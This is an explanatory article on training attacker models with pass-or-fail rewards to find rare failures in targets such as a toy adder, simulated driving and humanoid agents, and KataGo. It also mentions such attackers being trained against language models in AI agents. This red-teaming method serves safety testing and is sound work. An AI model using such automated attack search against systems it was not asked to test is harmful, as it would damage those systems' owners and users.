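# Training an attacker model to find rare failures from pass-or-fail feedback

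## Searching for rare failures when the only feedback is pass or fail

Automated failure search uses one program to find inputs that make another program fail. In one variant, the searching program is a machine-learning model that improves by trial and error. It proposes an input, the system under test responds, and a check reports only whether the system failed. Researchers have run such searches against simulated cars, Go programs and the language models inside AI agents, whose failures can be rare enough that ordinary testing misses them entirely. This rarity also makes the searching model hard to train, because if ten thousand attempts all pass, the model has almost no information about where to look next.

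The *target* is the model or agent under test. The *attacker* is a model that learns to propose inputs on which the target fails. The word implies no malice, since developers usually attack their own product before releasing it. The *judge* is the program, classifier or other model that decides whether the target failed. Its verdict on each attempt is the *failure signal*, which is 1 if the target failed and 0 if it did not, and which also serves as the attacker's reward. A failure counts only if it occurs on a *valid input*, one that the target could receive in use and on which a failure would matter.

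### A target that adds three-digit numbers

Suppose a target adds two three-digit numbers, each from 000 to 999, so there are 1,000,000 valid questions. The target always gets the same 100 wrong. The judge is a calculator that makes no mistakes. The *failure rate* is the probability that the target fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. If every valid question is equally likely, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

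*Exhaustive testing* means asking all 1,000,000 questions, which reveals all 100 errors. *Random probing* means drawing questions independently, and it takes about 10,000 queries on average to find the first error. The chance that 10,000 random questions contain no error is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%, and a tester needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding all 100 errors takes about 5.2 million queries on average, about five times as many as exhaustive testing, because independent draws repeat questions and the last few errors take very long to turn up.

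Suppose the tester asks *n* random questions and finds no error. If the failure rate were *p*, the chance of that outcome would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So, as a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the adder answers ten thousand questions correctly, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so 300 of the million possible sums could still be wrong. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million random questions, while testing every sum takes only one million.

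Most targets can't be tested exhaustively, and for them the rule is more limiting. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Random testing needs at least 100 million miles to show that a car meets that standard, and 300 million at 95% confidence.

### Learning from ones and zeros

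An attacker can beat random probing only if its early attempts improve its later ones. The usual tool for this is reinforcement learning. A language model writes by drawing one token at a time (a character or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution that its parameters determine, so it assigns some probability to every string it could write. Training draws strings from the model, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that strings with high scores become more probable. In the oldest version, called REINFORCE, the parameters θ move after *N* attempts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ in the direction

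$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the attacker writes *y*. An attempt with reward 1 pulls its own probability up. An attempt with reward 0 drops out of the sum. Nothing in the expression depends on the inside of the target, and there are no near misses: a question that almost tripped the adder earns the same 0 as 000+000.

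Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, showed that REINFORCE learns little when success is rare. They used it to train an image classifier with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. The classifier started with a low success rate and made no meaningful progress even with 1,024 attempts per picture, while ordinary training on the labels improved it steadily. Their alternative divides the sum by the number of successful attempts instead of by *N*, so a single success gets full weight. With enough attempts, this method came close to ordinary training, but its update is still zero when no attempt earns a reward.

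### Valid questions have to come from somewhere

An attacker that can write any seven-character string of digits and "+" has 11⁷ = 19,487,171 strings to choose from, and the 1,000,000 valid questions make up about 5% of them. If it starts by writing these strings uniformly at random, it finds an error about 5 times in a million attempts. If it starts by writing only valid questions, each equally often, it finds an error 100 times in a million. The target and its errors are the same in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the *starting distribution*, the distribution of inputs that the attacker proposes before any training against the target.

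Limiting the alphabet to eleven characters makes errors easier to find by chance. With the 95 printable characters on a keyboard, a random seven-character string causes an error about once in 700 billion attempts.

Until its first success, the attacker cannot learn from the failure signal to write valid questions. The string "4++19+3" scores 0 because it is not a question, and "123+456" scores 0 because the target adds it correctly, so the attacker cannot tell that the second string was the better attempt. It must therefore be able to write valid questions before the search begins, and for text the obvious way to ensure this is to start from a pre-trained language model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives syntactic validity as an example of the knowledge that such a model brings to reinforcement learning, since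 its programs and proofs are at least syntactically valid even when they are useless.

### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

The dominant algorithm for training language models on pass-or-fail rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes a group of *K* attempts at the same task (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). GRPO calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

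The adder's attacker has only one task, to write a question that the target gets wrong, so a group is 64 questions. If one of them hits an error, the mean reward is 1/64 and the standard deviation is 0.124, which gives the hit an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the 63 misses about −0.13. The update then pushes the attacker strongly toward the hit and weakly away from each miss. If all 64 miss or all 64 hit, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a penalty for straying from the starting model, if the set-up has one, still acts in such groups. This penalty carries no information about where the failures are.

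*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's reach. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps while the run used up compute. The model had nothing to learn from because all attempts in each group received the same reward, not because of a bug.

How often, then, is a group useful? Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, who train attackers against language models, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *K* fail with probability $(1-p)^K$ and all *K* succeed with probability $p^K$. What remains is the chance of a useful group:

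$$1-(1-p)^K-p^K.$$

For small *p*, this probability is close to *Kp*. Larger groups are therefore useful more often, but they use proportionally more attempts, so getting one useful group still takes about 1/*p* attempts. Random probing takes about as many attempts to find the first error.

| Attacker's starting distribution | Chance that one attempt hits an error | Useful groups, *K* = 64 | Attempts per useful group |
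|---|---|---|---|
| Random seven-character strings | 5 in a million | 0.03% | about 195,000 |
| Valid questions only | 100 in a million | 0.64% | about 10,000 |

Training an attacker takes more than one useful group. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many it takes in a small artificial world. Their models played text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest but, after repeated failures, another tool becomes the better choice. They controlled how often the pre-training games showed that switch, then trained the models with GRPO on a 0/1 reward. Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups in which switching would win at least once, which they could compute before training. With 10 such groups expected, one in ten runs learned it. With about 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.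 On four to eight times the standard training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned on the standard budget, almost exactly as the expected count predicted.

If the figure of 35 also holds for the adder, an attacker that starts from valid questions would need about 350,000 attempts for a 50% chance of learning anything, roughly a third of an exhaustive test. One that starts from random strings would need 6.8 million. These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The threshold comes from puzzle models of at most 85 million parameters, and a lower learning rate alone raised it two- to threefold. The estimates may also be too high, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that runs that repeatedly met the same problems did better than the count implied, and the adder's attacker meets the same task in every group.

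Discarding the useless groups is common practice, but it does not reduce the number of questions needed. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until a batch contains only groups with mixed results. This works well on mathematics problems that the model solves some of the time. But each batch holds 512 groups of 16, and filling one with mixed groups from the adder would take about 5 million questions, five times as many as the exhaustive test.

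Yin and colleagues distinguish sparse rewards from the *cold start*, in which the untrained attacker never succeeds and waiting longer does not help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows that methods designed for scarce rewards do not necessarily help with a cold start. It tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on finding a path through a star-shaped graph of ten branches with ten nodes each, a task the model never solved. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as expected. So did three methods meant to extract more from each attempt: one that assigned credit to single steps, one that rewarded progress, and one that encouraged varied answers. The first two estimate the worth of an intermediate step by checking how often attempts that continue from it succeed, so when none ever succeeds, the estimate is zero everywhere. When the researchers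 supplied a stronger helper model that did succeed from some steps, the estimates became informative but training still failed, probably because the helper solved the task too differently. Training worked when they added smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, to the training set. Adding graphs with two branches, or with branches of two nodes, did not help, because the model could solve those with shortcuts that fail on the large ones.

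### The pull of the starting distribution

A reward for failures alone gives an attacker no reason to stay near the kind of input it started with. Many training set-ups therefore charge it for moving away. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained attacker π and the starting distribution *a*: the average of $\log(\pi(y)/a(y))$ over the strings *y* that the trained attacker writes. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the attacker comes to favour strings that it used to write rarely. Training then maximises

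$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a),$$

with a coefficient β that sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the penalty, on the ground that a model which learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its start anyway.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what the penalty does when rewards are 0 or 1. The best possible attacker writes *y* with probability proportional to $a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This multiplies the starting weight of every input on which the target fails by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights unchanged. For the adder and an attacker that starts from valid questions, β = 0.2 gives a factor of 148 and a best attacker that succeeds 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and the best attacker succeeds 69% of the time. As β shrinks toward zero, the best attacker approaches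 the starting distribution conditioned on failure, which here means writing each of the 100 questions the adder gets wrong 1% of the time.

A starting weight of zero stays zero under any multiplication. If the starting attacker never writes a number that ends in 5, the ideal trained attacker never does either, and any errors among those questions stay hidden. A neural language model gives no string a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in 10¹⁵ is effectively zero in any practical run. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because a string that the attacker never samples never earns a reward. The conditional distribution also preserves the relative frequencies of the failures, so an error that the starting attacker proposed a thousand times less often than another remains a thousand times rarer.

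For a mathematically simple class of models, Foster and colleagues prove a related lower limit on the number of samples any algorithm must draw. The limit is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the optimal model to its probability under the starting model, or a cap that rises steeply as β falls, whichever is smaller. For the adder, the ratio is 10,000 with valid questions and about 195,000 with random strings. No training rule can get below this limit, though a better starting distribution lowers it.

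### Errors that share a pattern and errors that do not

On these figures, an attacker needs as many attempts to get its first useful group as random probing needs to find its first error, and it then needs dozens more useful groups. Whether training the attacker is worth the extra attempts depends on how the errors relate to one another.

Suppose the adder fails exactly when both numbers end in 5 and the sum is 1,000, as in 455+545 or 125+875. There are 100 such questions, because the first number can be 005, 015 and so on up to 995, and it determines the second. These errors share a cause, which is that the last digits add up to 10 and the carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. Each error the attacker finds can therefore help it find the other 99. If it has learned only to make both numbers end in 5, it draws from 10,000 questions, of which 1% are errors, a hundred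 times the initial rate. Its groups of 64 are then useful 47% of the time instead of 0.64%. Once it also makes the tens digits add up to 9, a tenth of its attempts succeed, and once it does the same with the hundreds digits, all of them do.

If the 100 errors are instead scattered at random over the million questions, every question not yet asked is equally likely to be an error, whatever the earlier results were. No method of choosing the next question is then better than any other, as long as it never repeats one. A neural network and a clerk who works upward from 000+000 would both find the first error after 9,901 questions on average and the last after 990,100. An attacker can memorise the errors it has found, but it can't use them to predict where the rest are. Foster and colleagues make the general point for language models that, without further assumptions, learning a near-optimal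 policy requires enumerating the possible responses.

Real adders tend to fit the first case. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small networks on sums and found that the early ones made errors on long carries. An earlier single-layer network, about 99% accurate overall, answered 0901 instead of 1001 to 555+446 because it lost a carry that runs through several columns. Because the errors had a common cause, the researchers could generate more questions of the same kind and add them to the training data. After that, 29 of their 46 networks made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions. The remaining errors would have been hard to measure by random probing. A network could answer a million random questions correctly and still get 30,000 of the 10¹⁰ possible five-digit additions wrong.

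Large language models make arithmetic errors that are partly predictable and partly nearly random. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models, the newest from 2025, on adding numbers of up to 100 digits without showing their work. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model shifts a number by a few places before adding. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. GPT-5 was also noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because it processes digits in blocks of three. An attacker could learn all these patterns from pass-or-fail feedback. But which of the columns adding up to 9 or 10 goes wrong looked close to random, and independent from one column to the next.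 The attacker can therefore learn to make failure more likely by including many such columns, but it can't predict which of them will fail.

The puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer some evidence that reinforcement learning exploits shared structure. Their world had nine rules on which a model could learn to switch tools. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the rules, 53 learned all nine and 19 learned some. In one run, the model never tried switching on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers suspect that a single mechanism serves every rule, though they did not look inside the networks to check. If so, an attacker can learn to write an input that it would practically never have written at the start, provided the input resembles ones that have already succeeded.

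### A perfect score with one error in hand

Papers on trained attackers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of the attacker's attempts on which the target fails. Suppose the attacker discovers that the adder gets 455+545 wrong and writes only that problem from then on. Its attack success rate is now 100%, but it has found only 1 of the adder's 100 errors. A second attacker that picks among all 100 errors at random, with equal probability, also has a 100% success rate, and it produces all of them in about 520 attempts on average. The two attackers differ in *coverage*, the share of all failures that a search finds.

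Training with a 0/1 reward does not favor the second attacker. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat because every distribution that contains only successes earns the same maximum reward, whether it covers all of them or just one. If the aim is only to see any failure at all, Uesato and colleagues note that running the single worst input over and over is even the fastest method, provided the target fails with some probability on each input and the tester knows those probabilities.

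In theory, the KL penalty favours varied successes, because the conditional distribution is closer to the starting model than any other distribution that always succeeds. Dymetman argues that in practice a weak penalty tends to concentrate probability on a few successes. A language model can easily learn to write one string reliably, but it may be unable to reproduce the exact proportions of a large, irregular set, so training moves it towards a high-scoring distribution it can represent. In a toy model with nine successful sequences, β = 0.2 left 97% of the probability on three of them, and β = 0.1 left 97% on one. The conditional distribution would have given about half its probability to the six sequences that training largely eliminated at β = 0.2. The evidence is a qualitative argument and a demonstration on 27 three-symbol strings, and no theorem supports the general claim. However,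 it is consistent with the loss of variety that several groups have observed in language models after training on pass-or-fail rewards.

Rewards for common failures can also make rare ones harder to find. In the puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the familiar key kept earning rewards, and when the switch was too rare for any run to learn, training cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. An attacker faces the same problem when its target has one frequent kind of error and several rare kinds. It keeps earning rewards for the frequent kind, and each update makes the rare kinds less likely to come up.

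The attack success rate also doesn't measure how often the target fails in ordinary use. Both attackers score 100% against an adder that is wrong once in 10,000 questions. Estimating that failure rate from the failures an attacker finds requires importance sampling, which corrects for how the attacker chose its questions.

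## Simulated driving and humanoid control: learning from agents that fail more often

An early study of this problem used simulated machines rather than text. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train agents to drive a racing car or keep a humanoid body upright, then searched for the rare starting conditions from which those agents fail. Their attacker picks the conditions most likely to cause a failure from a large supply of valid ones, rather than writing its own. Earlier versions of the same agent failed more often, and the attacker learns from them which conditions to pick.

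### Two targets that rarely fail

The driving agent steers around a track in the racing simulator TORCS. Each input is a track shape described by twelve numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. The humanoid agent controls a body with 21 degrees of freedom in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each input is a starting pose, and the agent fails if the body's head drops below a fixed height. One run from one input is an *episode*, and the simulator judges whether it is a failure.

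Valid inputs are easy to generate in both domains. For driving, a program draws waypoints at random and discards any track that crosses itself. For the humanoid, the researchers ran a separately trained agent 100,000 times, discarded the runs in which it fell and the first ten seconds of the others, and kept the remaining 60 million poses. The other agent had stayed up from each of these poses, so an impossible starting pose can't explain a fall by the target.

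The researchers also made the target agents more reliable than usual so that failures would be rare. Practice on sharper turns cut the driving agent's failure rate about twentyfold, and demonstrations from another agent cut the humanoid's about fourfold. They trained five agents in each domain. The median driving agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes and the median humanoid once in 110,000.

### Why the final agent teaches so little

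Whether the target fails depends on both the starting condition *x* and chance events after the start, so Uesato and colleagues define *f*(*x*) as the probability of failure when the target starts from *x*. A tester who knew *f* could choose the starting condition most likely to cause a failure.

The usual way to estimate *f* is to run the target from many random starting conditions and fit a classifier to the results. But training the humanoid took a little under 300,000 episodes, and running the finished agent for 300,000 more would produce only two or three failures, which is too few for a classifier to learn *f*.

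The training log contains far more failures, because the agent fell often while it was learning, and it includes the starting pose and outcome of every episode. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict failure from the starting condition, how far the agent's training had progressed and, where applicable, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions. They left out the beginning of training, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

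A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability splits into two factors,

$$f(x,\text{agent}) = g(x)\,h(\text{agent}),$$

where *g* measures how hard the starting condition is and *h* how prone the agent is to fail. If an early version fails once in 100 episodes and the final one once in 100,000, the early version supplies a thousand times as many failures per episode, and each of them carries information about *g*. The value of *h* for the final agent remains poorly known. For the search this doesn't matter, because an error in *h* multiplies every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking of the starting conditions unchanged.

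Real agents don't factorise so neatly. The method needs their weak and strong versions to fail in related ways. If training eliminates the common kind of fall and leaves one that was always rare, the predictor will steer testing towards poses that the agent now handles. Uesato and colleagues concede that their approach is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Target curricula for language models, in which an attacker trains on weak models before attacking a strong one, depend on a similar assumption.

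### Filtering valid inputs

To search for a failure, the attacker draws *n* valid starting conditions at random, scores them all with the predictor, and runs the target on the one with the highest score. If the target passes, the attacker draws a new batch. The researchers set *n* to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, which is practical because scoring an input takes far less computation than simulating an episode.

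The attacker chooses from fresh batches of sampled inputs rather than searching directly for the input that maximises the predictor. That maximum may be hard to find, and the predictor may be wrong there. Fresh batches also spread the tests over different inputs and guarantee validity, since the attacker can only choose inputs the sampler generates.

| Median case | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
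| Episodes to first failure, random probing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random probing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, predictor already trained | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Even in the worst of the five cases, the predictor needed only 11 episodes for driving and 56 for the humanoid. The gain is smaller in hours than in episodes, but still large. Searching with a trained predictor is about 147 times as fast as random probing for driving and 770 times as fast for the humanoid. These factors drop to 27 and 61 when the time to train the predictor is included. A tester trains the predictor only once per target, so the training time matters less when they want many failures than when they want one.

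For the humanoid search, the researchers attacked the version of each agent that was most reliable by their own predictor-based estimate, rather than the last version. This probably made the search harder, since it favours versions on which the predictor finds few failures.

### Old failures go out of date

A simpler way to use the training log is to replay it, running the final agent from every starting condition that once made it fail, most recent first. On the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, one eleventh as many as random probing but about 300 times as many as the predictor. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to cope with every logged case but still fell from other poses. On driving, it found no failures for any of the five agents. They had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test allowed, so fewer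 than 20 of the logged failures were on valid tracks, and the final agents passed them all. The predictor, trained on the same kind of log, still found failures within a few episodes, so the log evidently contained a pattern that still predicted failures after the agents had learned to handle the logged cases.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later measured how quickly individual cases become outdated by re-running 4,547 starting conditions from the training log of an agent that parks a car. Of these, 71 that had failed during training now passed, and 20 that had passed now failed. The failure rate dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%, which implies that more than half of the logged failures no longer occurred. Earlier evaluations of such predictors had treated the old outcomes as correct.

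One of those evaluations is in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023). Biagiola and Tonella replaced the filtering step with a search that repeatedly alters a starting condition to raise its predicted risk, under the same validity rules as in training, and reported 50% more failures than the filtering method found. But their recommended search starts from logged failures, so it can replay known ones. Xu and colleagues counted only new failures, checked on the final agent. Their predictor learns from the log how an episode unfolds step by step, then generates episodes from a new starting condition. Across three tasks, with equal numbers of simulator runs, it found on average 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest earlier predictor. So old logs are still useful for training a predictor, even though their labels are a poor test of it.

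Another option is to correct the predictor during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) does this using results from the agent under test, which makes finding failures more efficient. The method still depends on a reasonable initial predictor.

### From failures to a failure rate

The failures that a search finds can still yield the failure rate, if importance sampling corrects for how the attacker chose its inputs. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that input *x* comes up in ordinary use, so that the failure rate is $p=\sum_x P(x)f(x)$. The tester draws inputs from some other distribution *q*, called the proposal, and gives each failure the weight *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). With $C_t$ equal to 1 if attempt *t* fails and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate after *n* attempts is

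$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t .$$

This is correct on average because $\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=p$, as long as *q* gives some probability to every input that can both occur and fail.

The three-digit adder shows what happens when it doesn't. Each question has *P* = 1/1,000,000. An attacker that picks evenly among all 100 errors has *q* = 1/100, so every attempt is a failure with weight 1/10,000, and the estimate equals the true failure rate from the first attempt. An attacker that only writes 455+545 has *q* = 1, so its estimate is one in a million, which is a hundred times too low, and more attempts would not reveal the mistake.

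Which proposal gives the steadiest estimate? The variance of one term in the sum is $\sum_x P(x)^2f(x)/q(x)-p^2$, so the tester wants to make the first part small. Since the probabilities *q*(*x*) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_x P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\Big)^2\le\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The left side doesn't depend on *q*, so it is a lower bound for every proposal. A proposal reaches it exactly when *q*(*x*) is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If one starting pose is 100 times as likely as another to cause a fall, its frequency relative to ordinary use should therefore be only ten times as high. If the tester oversampled it a hundredfold, the occasional fall from a safer pose would carry a very large weight and throw the estimate off. For a deterministic target such as the adder, *f* is always 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing.

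Uesato and colleagues substitute their predictor for the unknown *f*. They draw a valid input, keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise discard it without running the target. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as it never outputs zero for an input that can make the target fail.

This method needed 750 driving episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random probing needed 11,000. On the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes and random probing needed 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction in the humanoid search, because a search can stop at one failure but an estimate has to draw on every kind. The researchers take this result as evidence of good coverage, since the estimate's variance would be very large if the predictor badly undersampled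 some kind of failure. They were able to check this against 20 million random episodes. A tester with a limited budget and no such check would often see none of the undersampled failures and report too low a rate.

The savings mattered when Uesato and colleagues had to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random probing could not rank them. That is 10,000 episodes per version, too few to separate agents that fail once in tens of thousands of episodes. In a workshop version of the paper, they report that in the median run, the version chosen by random probing failed once in 30,000 episodes and the one chosen with the predictor failed once in 100,000. The last version from training failed once in 50,000, so choosing it without any testing would have been better than relying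 on random probing.

### Failure as a threshold

Engineers had studied rare failures long before 2018. Two of their standard tools, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, rely on a score that rises as failure approaches. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a system fails when a continuous output exceeds a threshold. Subset simulation adds a series of lower thresholds leading up to that one. If one run in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, five such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, though each step only has to sample a one-in-ten event. The cross-entropy method keeps the highest-scoring runs, fits a new sampling distribution to them, draws new runs from it, and repeats.

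Uesato and colleagues did not test either method, arguing that neither would work well with a binary signal. They are right about the signal as they define it, because if every run except the failures scores 0, there is no intermediate threshold to set and no group of promising runs to keep. Fitting a proposal distribution to the failures themselves would take many more than 300,000 humanoid episodes.

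Their two simulators, however, did provide a graded score. The humanoid fails when its head falls below a certain height, so the head's lowest point in an episode measures how close it came to failing. The distance between the car and the wall would do the same for driving. The paper thus shows that learning from weaker agents works without a graded score, but not that it beats the classical methods where one exists. Subset simulation, one of these methods, is already used in vehicle testing. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for autonomous driving, describes a version that uses risk scores. A tester who wanted to use it on language models would also have to supply some score.

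A graded score can also be useless, or even make the search slower. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random runs. One agent balances a pole on a cart, and all its successful runs earn the same reward. Random probing took 492 tests on average to find a first failure, while three methods guided largely by reward took between 1,617 and 2,341. On a second task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, low-reward runs surrounded the failures, and the best guided method needed 96 tests while random probing needed 2,177. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five guided methods and random probing twelve hours each. Random probing came second on the two simpler tasks, partly because it spends no time on guidance,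 but fell behind three of the guided methods on a realistic driving simulator. The agents they tested failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random runs, so these results are weak evidence about very rare failures.

### Adaptive stress testing, with and without a hint

In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the attacker chooses only the start of an episode. In *adaptive stress testing*, the attacker can intervene at every step, for example by adding an error to a sensor reading or making a pedestrian speed up. It searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. It receives a larger penalty for less probable disturbances, and a large extra penalty if the run ends without a failure.

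The method began with aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other planes. A failure was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The attacker chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, so it could produce only encounters that the simulator might have produced by chance. It received no reward for bringing planes close together. It found several categories of near collision, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

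The penalty for improbable disturbances gives the attacker feedback at every step but does not guide it toward failures. It may even steer the attacker away from them, because a mature system fails only after unlikely events. For cars, researchers therefore made the penalty for a run without a crash smaller the closer the car came to the pedestrian.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, asked what happens without the hint. Their simulated car approaches a crosswalk while the attacker controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's view of the pedestrian. They compared three attackers:

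- deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances;
- Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches more often;
- Go-Explore, which stores points it has reached in earlier runs, returns to one by repeating the same disturbances, and explores at random from there.

All three methods found crashes quickly in an easy scenario with the hint. In a harder scenario of 50 steps without the hint, deep reinforcement learning found none. Tree search and Go-Explore both succeeded, and tree search found the likelier crashes. When the researchers halved the time step, doubling the number of steps to 100, only Go-Explore found any. A second phase then improved Go-Explore's crashes by training a network backwards from the last step of a known crash, so that the network always started close to a failure.

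The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hint, because the easy scenario also placed the pedestrian where average behaviour leads to a crash. The harder scenarios do show that deep reinforcement learning can fail where a more systematic explorer succeeds with the same feedback. However, Go-Explore must be able to return to the middle of an earlier run, which is possible only if the same disturbances always lead to the same state.

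Adaptive stress testing also tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, often ones that no driver could have avoided, as Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the reward.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a commercial self-driving truck and ran into both problems again. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the attacker distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two thousand random runs produced no collision. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing with a distance hint caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, but the collisions followed much the same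 pattern.

They also trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on the 30% of runs in which the vehicles came closest, then repeated the process on the model's own samples, much as the cross-entropy method does. The diffusion model caused a collision in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but its collisions were more varied, and the sensor errors behind them were far more probable under the assumed noise model. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

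## Go: an attacker trained on wins and losses alone

The rules of Go provide a source of valid inputs, which the researchers had to build in the driving and humanoid experiments. Two players take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid or passing, and a player captures stones by surrounding them. A Go program's input is its opponent's moves, so any legal sequence of moves is valid, however strange it looks.

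In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A loss may only mean that the opponent is better, so the researchers looked for an attacker that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo would easily beat. They found one that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength but loses to amateurs.

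### Playing against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move (the *policy*) and an estimate of who will win (the *value*). Before it moves, KataGo normally looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses both outputs to decide which continuations to examine. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses every human at about 128 visits.

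The attacker uses the same type of network as the target, but with 1 million parameters instead of 47 million, and trains in much the same way. However, its opponent is a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learns only from its own moves. Training adjusts the value output to predict the result of the game and the policy output to match the moves the search preferred. A win makes the attacker's moves more probable indirectly, by raising the estimated value of the positions that led to it.

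A program that plays against itself can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The attacker can't, so its search queries the target instead. When the attacker is to move in position *x*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

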